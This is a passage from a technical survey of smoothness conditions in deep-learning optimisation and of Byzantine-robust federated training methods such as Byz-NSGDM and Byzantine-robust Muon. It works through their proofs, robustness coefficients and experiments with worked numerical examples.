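A negative value means the loss is still falling in the direction of the step when the step ends, and a positive value means the step has gone too far. With exact gradients and $\gamma L\le1$, the value cannot be positive, because the gradient changes during the step by no more than its own length, which is too little for the loss to start rising in that direction. The value was negative on average in simple convex problems, but positive in almost every deep-learning run. The exception was GPT-2 on one text collection, where shuffling the data or switching to another collection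 made the value positive.

The loss can fall even when this value is positive. On the parabola $\theta^2$ with a step size of 0.75, training moves from 2 to −1 and the loss falls from 4 to 1, yet the product is $(-2)\times(-3)=6$. Mini-batch noise can also make the average positive when steps are short, because noise pushes the parameters uphill as well as downhill. The test shows that the usual argument does not explain the progress of these runs, but it does not measure $\gamma L$.

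Some robust guarantees assume convex losses, and Tran and colleagues tested that assumption too. They measured the ratio of average slope to average excess loss, both relative to the final parameters of an earlier run. For a convex loss, this ratio is at least 1. It stayed above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for BERT, which would weaken a convex guarantee by factors of up to 2 and 10, respectively. For GPT-2 and ImageNet it was negative, so the convex argument fails there.

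### Curvature that grows with the gradient

A weaker condition, $(L_0,L_1)$-smoothness, allows the sharpness to be as large as $L_0+L_1\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|$. The function $\theta^4$ is not $L$-smooth for any finite $L$, but it satisfies this condition with $L_0=16$ and $L_1=1$. Its curvature $12\theta^2$ never exceeds $16+4|\theta|^3$, and the two are equal at $\theta=\pm2$.

Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025), in *Gluon*, tested a version with separate constants for each layer. They trained NanoGPT, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on the FineWeb text collection for 5,000 steps. For layer $i$ they estimated the curvature as

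$$\hat L_i=\frac{\|g_i^{\,k+1}-g_i^{\,k}\|_*}{\|\theta_i^{\,k+1}-\theta_i^{\,k}\|},$$

where $g_i^{\,k}$ is that layer's mini-batch gradient at step $k$. The two norms are matched to the optimiser and differ from ordinary length. They then chose constants so that $L_0+L_1\|g_i^{\,k+1}\|_*$ followed $\hat L_i$ as closely as possible, with an extra penalty for underestimates. The fit was close throughout training, with $L_0$ near zero in every layer. $L_1$ was about 70 for the transformer layers and 1.3 for the embedding layer. The theory then recommends step sizes of $1/L_1$, or 0.014 and 0.77, close to the 0.018 and 1.08 that earlier researchers had found by tuning.

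This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The optimiser moves each transformer layer by 0.018 and the embedding layer by 1.08 in every step, so $\hat L_i$ is the change in the gradient divided by a constant. The two gradients also come from different mini-batches. If they were unrelated vectors of equal length, their difference would be about $\sqrt2$ times as long as each, and the fit would give $L_0=0$ and an $L_1$ of $\sqrt2/0.018\approx79$ for the transformer layers and $\sqrt2/1.08\approx1.3$ for the embedding layer. Noise alone could therefore produce nearly the same constants, and the recommended step sizes would then follow from the ones used in the run.

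Two further tests partly address this objection. Riabinin and colleagues obtained a similarly close fit with AdamW, which does not move layers by a fixed distance. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with full gradients, which contain no mini-batch noise. The condition held approximately with $L_0 = 0$ and $L_1$ near 3 for most layers and 0.03 for the final one. But full-batch curvature also adapts to the step size, so these constants may not hold under other training settings.

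In *Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to GPT-2 models on FineWeb and to convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and again found close fits. Their full-batch check covers only the convolutional networks, because full gradients require too much computation for language models. They also found that curvature grew with the gradient in a six-layer Transformer trained on translation. Shulgin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), includes the NanoGPT study as a chapter, so it is not an independent test.

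The condition also provably fails for some networks. In the network with two weights, the gradient is zero at $u=100$, $v=0.01$ while the sharpness is about 20,000, so no $L_0$ and $L_1$ cover all parameters. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) prove in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* that it can fail for simple two-layer networks even if the layers have balanced weights or the loss includes a penalty on large weights. Following earlier work by Patel and colleagues, Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025) describe a feedforward network with four weights and a small recurrent network that violate it in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*. Both networks still violate the condition if its gradient norm is raised to any power below 2.

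### Curvature that follows the loss

Alimisis and colleagues propose a condition that uses the loss instead of the gradient to bound the sharpness, which may be at most $H_0+H_1(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*)$, where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss. Every $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth function satisfies this condition for some $H_0$ and $H_1$, but some functions that satisfy it are not $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth.

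For positive $x$, the function $2x+x\sin x$, from Liu, Ge and colleagues, has curvature that can be bounded using the loss but not using the slope. Its slope is zero at infinitely many points, and the curvature at those points grows roughly in proportion to $x$. The loss is always at least $x$, so a bound based on it works.

The loss-based condition also needs restrictions in the network with two weights, because the loss is zero at points of unlimited sharpness. One such restriction is a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2)$ on large weights. At points with $uv=1$, the sharpness is then $2(u^2+v^2)+\lambda$, which is $4/\lambda$ times the penalty, plus $\lambda$. The penalized loss now bounds the sharpness, but with $\lambda=10^{-4}$ the constant $H_1$ has to be about 40,000.

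Alimisis and colleagues trained ResNet50 and ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet with smaller images. They also trained language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on FineWeb. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of $10^{-4}$ throughout, and clipped gradients to length 1 for the language models. The estimated curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss, with more scatter for the image models. The estimate again compares gradients from two different mini-batches.

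The relation holds only early in training. In runs of the 70-million-parameter model with larger step sizes, curvature first fell with the loss, then rose towards the edge of stability while the loss kept falling. The first phase covered about 20% of the total decrease in loss and ended at the same loss regardless of step size or initial parameters.

Liu, Ge and colleagues allow the loss to be raised to any power in the smoothness condition. They measured curvature for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and for a small NanoGPT trained for 600 steps on Shakespeare's text. To estimate it, they compared the gradient at six points along each step with the gradient at the start and kept the largest ratio. On logarithmic scales, the curvature mostly followed a power of the loss.

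### Skewed clients and attackers

The measurements in this section come from training runs in which one party holds all the data and nobody attacks. They were taken along the paths of those runs, and Byzantine clients can change the path. In the two-weight network, an attacker who pushes the weights towards $u=10$, $v=0.1$ raises the curvature fiftyfold without changing any prediction. A value of $L$ measured without attackers may therefore not hold when there are attackers.

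Label skew can also make a client's loss more sharply curved than the average loss. Suppose a parameter matters only for one of ten equally common classes, and one client in ten holds only that class. Along that parameter, the client's loss has ten times the curvature of the average loss. If the average loss is at the edge of stability, with $\gamma L=2$, the client has $\gamma L_i=20$. This does no harm with one step per round, but if the client takes several local steps of the same size, each one multiplies its displacement from its own optimum by −19.

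The weaker conditions also behave differently under averaging. Alimisis and colleagues show that a sum of $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth functions need not be $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth, so the honest loss can violate the condition even if every client's loss satisfies it. By contrast, if every honest client's loss satisfies the loss-based condition with the same $H_0$ and $H_1$, the honest loss also satisfies it, with $H_0+H_1\Delta$ in place of $H_0$. Here $\Delta$ is the minimum of the honest loss minus the average of the honest clients' individual minimum losses. It is zero when the clients have identical data and tends to grow as their optima move apart.

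## Guarantees under weaker smoothness conditions

On the loss $\theta^4$, training with a fixed step size diverges if it starts too far from the minimum. The gradient is $4\theta^3$, so with $\gamma=0.01$ each round multiplies $\theta$ by $1-0.04\,\theta^2$. Once $|\theta|$ exceeds $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$, this factor is below −1 and $\theta$ moves further away every round. Starting from 8, it goes to −12.5, then 65, then about −11,000. No aggregation rule with a finite $\kappa$ can prevent this, because honest clients who all have this loss send the same vector and the rule must return it. A smaller step size raises the threshold, which is $1/\sqrt{2\gamma}$, but doesn't remove it.

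If the server instead uses only the direction of the aggregate and moves $\theta$ by 0.1 each round, $\theta$ goes from 8 to zero in 80 rounds and then stays within 0.1 of zero. Even if Byzantine clients reversed the direction in every round, $\theta$ would grow by only 0.1 per round.

### The formal condition

The loss $\theta^4$ satisfies $(L_0,L_1)$-smoothness, which lets the curvature grow with the gradient. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, use a version that needs only first derivatives. For every honest client $i$ and all $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

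$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta')\|\le\Big(L_0+L_1\sup_{u\in[\theta,\theta']}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(u)\|\Big)\|\theta-\theta'\| ,$$

where $[\theta,\theta']$ is the straight line between the two points. With $L_1=0$ this is ordinary smoothness. The function $e^{a\theta}$ is not $L$-smooth for any $L$, but its curvature is always $|a|$ times its slope, so $L_1=|a|$ is enough.

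The constant $L_1$ acts as the inverse of a distance. The condition implies that over a distance $r$ the gradient changes by at most

$$\big(L_0+L_1\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\|\big)\,e^{L_1r}\,r .$$

If $r$ is at most $1/(2L_1)$, the exponential is at most 1.65, so the gradient at the start of the step still bounds the curvature along the step. Ordinary gradient descent takes its longest steps where the gradient is largest, which is where the curvature may also be largest. Fixed-length steps avoid this problem because their length doesn't grow with the gradient.

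The condition still excludes ReLU networks, because their gradients jump. The gradient stays bounded near a jump, so as two points on opposite sides of it get closer, the right side of the inequality goes to zero but the left side does not. The evidence that networks without these jumps satisfy the condition is mixed, as the previous section described.

### Normalised momentum with robust aggregation

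Bolatov and colleagues call their method Byz-NSGDM, for Byzantine-robust normalised stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Each round has four steps:

1. Every honest client updates its momentum $m_t^{(i)}$ with a new mini-batch gradient, which gets weight $1-\beta$.
2. Honest clients send their momentum, and Byzantine clients send anything.
3. The server computes $R_t=F(m_t^{(1)},\dots,m_t^{(n)})$ with a robust rule.
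4. The server divides the aggregate by its length and takes a step of length $\gamma$, so that $\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\gamma R_t/\|R_t\|$.

The theorem assumes that every honest client's loss is $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth and bounded below, that mini-batch gradients are correct on average with variance at most $\sigma^2$, and that $G^2$ bounds the dissimilarity of honest gradients at every $\theta$. For $T$ rounds, it sets $\gamma=\gamma_0/(T+1)^{3/4}$ and $1-\beta=1/\sqrt{T+1}$, where $\gamma_0$ must be small compared with $1/L_1$. Then

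$$\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t)\|\ \le\ O\big(T^{-1/4}\big)+4\tilde\kappa\,G .$$

Here $\tilde\kappa$ is a robustness coefficient defined differently from $\kappa$, although the paper writes the floor as $4\kappa\zeta$. Halving the part of the bound that shrinks with more rounds takes 16 times as many rounds, which matches the $1/\sqrt T$ rate that ordinary proofs give for squared gradients with mini-batch noise. The bound holds only for the best round.

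The theorem prescribes extremely short steps. With 20 clients, three of them Byzantine, and the geometric median, $\gamma_0$ can be at most about $0.037/L_1$. Since every step has length $\gamma$, the parameters can move at most about $\gamma_0T^{1/4}$ over $T$ rounds. For $\theta^4$ with $L_1=1$, getting from 8 to 0 would take more than two billion rounds. The same function also satisfies the condition with $L_1=0.1$ and $L_0=1{,}600$, which lowers the minimum to about 230,000 rounds but makes the $L_0$ term in the bound much larger. Bolatov and colleagues' experiments used a step length that shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$ and a fixed $\beta$ of 0.9, which the theorem does not cover.

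### Three steps of the proof

The proof starts with the progress of a single step. If $\bar g_t$ is the honest gradient and $e$ the error $R_t-\bar g_t$, the slope of the loss in the direction of the aggregate satisfies

$$\Big\langle\bar g_t,\frac{R_t}{\|R_t\|}\Big\rangle\ \ge\ \|R_t\|-\|e\|\ \ge\ \|\bar g_t\|-2\|e\| .$$

Together with the smoothness condition, this gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t)\le\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1})-\gamma\|\bar g_t\|+2\gamma\|e\|+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}e^{\gamma L_1}\Big(L_0+\frac{L_1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|g_i\|\Big).$$

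With short normalised steps, the loss is guaranteed to fall if the error is less than half as long as the honest gradient. Under ordinary smoothness with $\gamma=1/L$, the error only has to be shorter than the gradient. The conditions differ because normalisation gives every step the same length. If the honest gradient is 0.1 and the error is −0.11, the aggregate is −0.01. Ordinary training then takes a tiny step in the wrong direction, while normalised training takes a full-length one.

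The last term contains the average length of the honest gradients, which can be much larger than the length of their average. The proof needs this average length because averaging does not preserve $(L_0,L_1)$-smoothness. Bolatov and colleagues bound it using the excess loss and the gap $\Delta$ between the honest minimum and the clients' own minimum losses. As a result, $\Delta$ appears, multiplied by $L_1^2$, in the part of the theorem's bound that shrinks.

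The second step splits the error into two parts. The first is the difference between the honest clients' average momentum and the current gradient, which comes from noise and from the lag caused by old gradients in the momentum. The noise is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(n-f)}$, and the lag is of the order of $\gamma L_0/(1-\beta)$, plus terms with $L_1$. The second part is the difference between the aggregate and the average momentum, which is at most $\tilde\kappa$ times the average distance between two honest clients' momentum vectors. That distance is at most $2G$, plus noise and lag. Since the bound multiplies the error by 2, the $2G$ term produces the floor of $4\tilde\kappa G$. Measuring distances from the honest mean instead of between pairs of clients would halve this floor.

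Finally, the proof sums the inequalities over all rounds. Under ordinary smoothness, the intermediate losses cancel. Here the terms with $L_1$ bring back the excess loss of earlier rounds, so Bolatov and colleagues give each round a slightly smaller weight than the last. The limit on $\gamma_0$ keeps every weight above $e^{-1/2}\approx0.61$. The schedule for $\gamma$ and $\beta$ makes the noise, the lag and the effect of the starting point shrink as $T^{-1/4}$.

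### A robustness coefficient without squares

The usual definition compares the squared error of a rule with the variance of the honest vectors. Bolatov and colleagues compare the error itself with the average distance from the honest mean:

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|\le\frac{\tilde\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\| .$$

The average distance is never larger than the standard deviation, so a rule with coefficient $\tilde\kappa$ also satisfies the usual definition with $\kappa=\tilde\kappa^2$. The reverse is false, because a few honest outliers raise the standard deviation much more than the average distance.

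Suppose one of 1,000 clients is Byzantine, one honest client sends 1 and the other 998 honest clients send 0. If the Byzantine client also sends 0, any robust rule must return 0, because 999 clients agree on it. The honest mean is 0.001, the standard deviation 0.032 and the average distance 0.002. The error is a thirtieth of the standard deviation but half of the average distance. In general, this example shows that for every rule

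$$\tilde\kappa\ \ge\ \frac{n-f}{2(n-2f)} ,$$

which is always at least 1/2. The lower limit on the usual $\kappa$, by contrast, goes to zero with the fraction of Byzantine clients. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, point out the same limit of 1/2 for a closely related definition.

The floor in the theorem is therefore never below $2G$, or $4G^2$ for the squared gradient. Under ordinary smoothness, the trimmed mean with full gradients and one Byzantine client among 1,000 has a guaranteed floor of about $0.001\,G^2$. When few clients are Byzantine, the lower bound for all algorithms is far smaller than the floor Bolatov and colleagues call irreducible. A proof that kept the squared definition would probably give a floor of order $\sqrt\kappa\,G$. Malinovsky and colleagues include a version of this kind for ordinary smoothness.

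The proven values of $\tilde\kappa$ also differ from the usual ones. For the geometric median, $\tilde\kappa=2\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)$, or 2.43 with three Byzantine clients out of 20. For the coordinate-wise median, the paper's bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The network in the paper's MNIST test has about 109,000 parameters, so this bound is about 800.

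The factor $\sqrt d$ is avoidable. No honest vector can be further from the mean than half the sum of all the distances, so any rule with a coefficient $\kappa$ in the usual sense satisfies the new definition with

$$\tilde\kappa\le\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,(n-f)}{2}} .$$

For 20 clients, three of them Byzantine, this gives 7.1 for the coordinate-wise median and 1.35 for the trimmed mean, regardless of model size. The trimmed mean therefore has a better guarantee than the geometric median here too.

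With nearest neighbour mixing (NNM), which replaces each vector by the average of its nearest neighbours, the coefficient is at most $(8\tilde\kappa+4)\frac{f}{n-f}C$ if no honest vector's distance from the mean is more than $C$ times the average distance. With $C=2$, the bound for the geometric median rises from 2.43 to 8.3, so the theory predicts no benefit from mixing at this fraction of Byzantine clients, as with the usual coefficient.

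### Experiments with normalised steps

Bolatov and colleagues compared their method, Byz-NSGDM, with ordinary client momentum on 20 clients, three of them Byzantine. They applied NNM before each aggregation rule, which was Krum, the geometric median or a coordinate-wise rule. They tested both a constant step size and one that shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, and tuned the step sizes for each combination.

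The first test used MNIST, sorted by digit and split into one piece per client, to train a small three-layer network for 1,500 rounds. When Byzantine clients sent reversed gradients, Byz-NSGDM reached 86.0% to 86.1% accuracy, while ordinary momentum reached 81.8% with shrinking steps and 76.5% to 78.8% with constant steps. Under the other two attacks, all methods scored between 88% and 96%, and none was clearly best. One of these attacks flips labels. In the other, which Bolatov and colleagues call "mimic", after 50 honest rounds the Byzantine clients send the honest mean multiplied by −2 rather than copying an honest client.

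The MNIST result does not show that curvature caused the difference, because reversed gradients partly cancel the honest ones and shorten the aggregate, which slows ordinary training. Dividing the aggregate by its length removes this slowdown even when the loss has constant curvature.

The second test used the loss $\|\theta\|^4$ with ten parameters, starting from a vector of ones. The final gradient norm was about 6 to 7 millionths for Byz-NSGDM, 13 to 14 millionths for constant steps and 40 to 90 millionths for shrinking steps. This loss is extremely flat near its minimum, so the gradient norms differ proportionally more than the distances from the minimum do. A gradient norm of 6.5 millionths corresponds to a distance of 0.012, and one of 13.5 millionths to 0.015.

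In this test, honest clients' gradients differed by fixed random shifts of length about 0.1. With this $G$, the theorem's lower bound is at least 0.24 for any aggregation rule, more than 30,000 times the measured gradient, so the attacks were far from the worst case.

The third test trained a small GPT with about 400,000 parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare's text, with a different passage at each client. Byz-NSGDM ended with a perplexity between 10.1 and 10.7, and the other methods mostly between 11 and 12.6. Perplexity is the number of equally likely characters that would leave the model just as uncertain.

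Malinovsky and colleagues tested normalised momentum on larger models in November 2026. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, and a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.1. For aggregation, they used bucketing followed by the geometric median. Under a mimic attack that copies an honest client, ordinary momentum reached 29.7% and normalised momentum 44.3%.

The paper's own method uses Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix separately. It replaces the aggregated momentum with a nearby orthogonal matrix, so the step is equally long in every direction the matrix acts on. The method reached 84.3% under the same attack. Without an attack, it reached 88.0% and normalised momentum reached 49.0%, so most of the gap under attack comes from faster training within the 500 rounds.

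They also trained a language model with 38 million parameters on short stories, with seven honest clients and two Byzantine ones. The table shows perplexity per byte (lower is better) on unseen stories after 1,200 rounds.

| Method | No attack | Honest mean shifted by many standard deviations | Honest mean times −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary momentum | 5.04 | 7.03 | 8.04 |
| Normalised momentum | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.60 |
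| Muon | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

The attacks hardly affected either of the methods that use fixed-length steps. The comparison may be unfair to ordinary momentum, because its best step size was the largest one tested.

### Honest clients with different quartic losses

The theorem of Bolatov and colleagues weakens the smoothness assumption but keeps the strictest form of the assumption about client differences. Suppose half of the honest clients have the loss $\theta^4$ and the other half $3\theta^4$. Both losses are $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth, but their gradients are $4\theta^3$ and $12\theta^3$, so the variance is $16\,\theta^6$, which is 16 at $\theta=1$ and 16 million at $\theta=10$. No finite $G$ bounds it for all $\theta$, as in the least-squares example earlier, so the theorem does not apply. The synthetic experiment avoids this problem by giving all honest clients the same quartic loss plus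 a fixed shift in the gradient.

These clients satisfy $(G,B)$-dissimilarity with $G=0$ and $B^2=1/4$, but the analyses that use this condition assume ordinary smoothness. Ruan and colleagues combine it with an $L$-smooth loss, and the lower bound in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* is for quadratic client losses.

Malinovsky and colleagues also let client differences grow with the honest gradient. They require the average distance between honest gradients and their mean, measured in a norm that suits the optimiser, to be at most $B\|\bar g\|+\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a constant. But they assume that every honest client's loss is $L$-smooth in that norm. Their guarantee for non-convex losses also requires $4\tilde\kappa B<1$, where $\tilde\kappa$ is their version of the unsquared coefficient. Since $\tilde\kappa$ can't be guaranteed below 1/2, $B$ must be below 1/2 even if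 only one client in a thousand is Byzantine.

For full gradients, a short calculation relaxes both conditions at once. Under $(G,B)$-dissimilarity and the usual definition of $\kappa$, the aggregation error is at most $\sqrt\kappa\,(G+B\|\bar g_t\|)$, and the average length of the honest gradients is at most $(1+B)\|\bar g_t\|+G$. Inserting both into the one-step inequality and adding up the rounds gives

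$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\bar g_t\|\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt\kappa\,G+\frac{F_0}{\gamma T}+\frac{\gamma}{2}e^{\gamma L_1}(L_0+L_1G)}{1-2\sqrt\kappa\,B-\frac{\gamma}{2}L_1(1+B)\,e^{\gamma L_1}} ,$$

as long as the denominator is positive. For short steps, this requires $\kappa B^2<1/4$, compared with $\kappa B^2<1$ under ordinary smoothness. With $B=0$, the floor for the squared gradient is $4\kappa G^2$ instead of $\kappa G^2$.

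For the two quartic losses, $2\sqrt\kappa\,B$ is 0.46 when the trimmed mean is used with 20 clients, three of them Byzantine. The bound therefore applies, and the floor shrinks to zero as the step length does. This calculation leaves out mini-batch noise. Including it would require momentum, and the proof would then have to bound the lag of each client's momentum when gradients can differ without limit.

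### Normalisation under ordinary smoothness

Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, had already analysed essentially the same algorithm as Byz-NSGDM. Bolatov and colleagues learned of that work only while preparing their final version. Yang and colleagues assume an $L$-smooth loss and identical data at all clients, and obtain the same $T^{-1/4}$ rate. Their bound has no error floor because the honest clients' gradients then differ only by noise.

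Their reason for normalising was batch size. For a fixed total number of gradient computations, larger batches reduce the noise that Byzantine clients can hide in but leave fewer training steps. The best batch size in their bound therefore grows with the Byzantine fraction $\delta$, in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{c\,\delta\,(1+c\,\delta n)}{n(1-\delta)}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $c$ is the constant from the older definition of robustness. With 20 clients and $c=1$, raising the fraction from 5% to 20% makes the best batch 2.3 times as large. Large batches reduced the accuracy of ordinary momentum even without an attack, and normalisation reduced this loss.

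The server can also scale each client's gradient to length one before taking a weighted average, as Fed-NGA does in *Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (Zuo, Yan and colleagues, 2024). A Byzantine client can then shift the average no further than an honest client with the same amount of data, and the server's computation grows only linearly with the number of clients and the number of parameters.

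Fed-NGA's guarantee needs an $L$-smooth loss, which the paper calls Lipschitz continuity, and a bound $\xi$ on the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the overall gradient. If honest clients hold a fraction $h$ of the data, the best floor that the first theorem allows for the gradient norm is

$$\frac{8h}{(2h-1)^2}\,(\sigma+\xi) .$$

The floor is 13.9 times $\sigma+\xi$ for $h=0.85$ and still 8 times $\sigma+\xi$ if every client is honest. Mini-batch noise remains in the floor because the clients do not use momentum.

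Zuo and colleagues also give conditions under which the error vanishes, using a bound on how much honest gradients differ in direction, regardless of length. The clients with losses $\theta^4$ and $3\theta^4$ have gradients that always point the same way, so they satisfy this bound even though their losses are not $L$-smooth. With one parameter, two clients with different optima have opposite gradients everywhere between those optima, so a useful bound on direction requires a shared optimum. This is why the result does not contradict the lower bound on the error.

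Malinovsky and colleagues keep the parameters in a bounded region by using weight decay, which multiplies them by $1-\lambda$ before each step. If every step has length at most $\gamma$, the parameters stay within a distance of zero equal to the larger of their starting distance and $\gamma/\lambda$, whatever Byzantine clients send. With $\gamma=0.08$ and $\lambda=0.01$, training that starts at 8 stays between −8 and 8. On that interval, $\theta^4$ is $L$-smooth with $L=768$, and the gradients of $\theta^4$ and $3\theta^4$ differ by a bounded amount, although the constant $G$ would have to be very large, at 2,048.

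The theorem for this version covers only star-convex losses. A loss is star-convex if, along the straight line from any point to the minimum, it never exceeds the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. Neural network losses do not generally satisfy this condition.

Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, drop a different assumption, that gradients are bounded everywhere. Many earlier proofs for differentially private training relied on it, though it fails even for a parabola. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a client's messages, and clients usually achieve it by clipping their updates and adding random noise. The new method, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, combines clipping, two layers of momentum and a robust aggregation rule.

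The analysis assumes $L$-smooth losses and noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. One version bounds the differences between honest gradients only at the starting point. Smoothness makes this possible, because an $L$-smooth loss with excess $F$ has a gradient no longer than $\sqrt{2LF}$. The general error bound therefore contains $LF_0$, where $F_0$ is the excess loss at the start. Without ordinary smoothness, this argument would have to be replaced. The experiments used small networks on MNIST.

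### Convex losses with kinks

Some guarantees allow gradients that jump, as those of $|\theta|$ do at zero, but only for convex losses. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) studies an adversary who replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples. Only the average loss over the whole population has to be smooth. The algorithm uses gradients evaluated at the point nearest to the current parameters on a fine grid. Because the average loss is smooth, its gradient at that point is close enough to its gradient at the current parameters.

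If the average loss has kinks, Gao and colleagues first replace it with its average over a small neighbourhood of each point. For $|\theta|$ and a window of $\pm h$, the result near zero is

$$\frac{\theta^2+h^2}{2h},$$

a parabola with curvature $1/h$ that differs from $|\theta|$ by at most $h/2$. A window of 0.1 gives $L=10$ and an error of at most 0.05. The slope of the original loss must be bounded.

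For parameters in a convex region of diameter $D$ and $N$ examples, the excess loss is of the order of

$$D\,\sigma\Big(\sqrt\varepsilon+\sqrt{d/N}\Big),$$

up to logarithms, where $\sigma$ bounds the standard deviation of example gradients in any direction. Gao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

This result could apply to clients if each client's whole loss function were treated as one example drawn from a common population. The first term would then correspond to the usual floor, with $\varepsilon$ as the Byzantine fraction. But the second term becomes as small as the first only with about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, which is ten million clients for a model with a million parameters and 10% Byzantine clients. The result also assumes that the adversary fixes the false loss functions before training begins, whereas Byzantine clients can choose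 new vectors in every round.

Subgradient methods handle kinks directly. A subgradient is the slope of a straight line that touches a convex function and never rises above it. At the kink of $|\theta|$, every number between −1 and 1 is a subgradient. These methods use shrinking steps, because steps of a fixed size can jump back and forth across the kink forever.

*Resilient Distributed Optimization* (2022) and *Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries* (2024) develop such methods for networks without a server, where clients exchange parameters with their neighbours and only a limited number of each client's neighbours are Byzantine. In the 2024 paper, the step size in round $k$ is $c_1/(k+c_2)$. The step sizes shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, so training can still cover any distance. On $|\theta|$ with $c_1=c_2=1$, covering a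 distance of 8 takes about 1,700 rounds.

The same paper assumes that one constant $M$ bounds every subgradient at every point. This excludes $\theta^4$ and even $\theta^2$, unless the parameters stay in a bounded region. It also implies that honest gradients never differ by more than $G=M$, which is again the strict uniform bound on client differences. These methods allow the kinks found in ReLU networks, but the losses of those networks are not convex.
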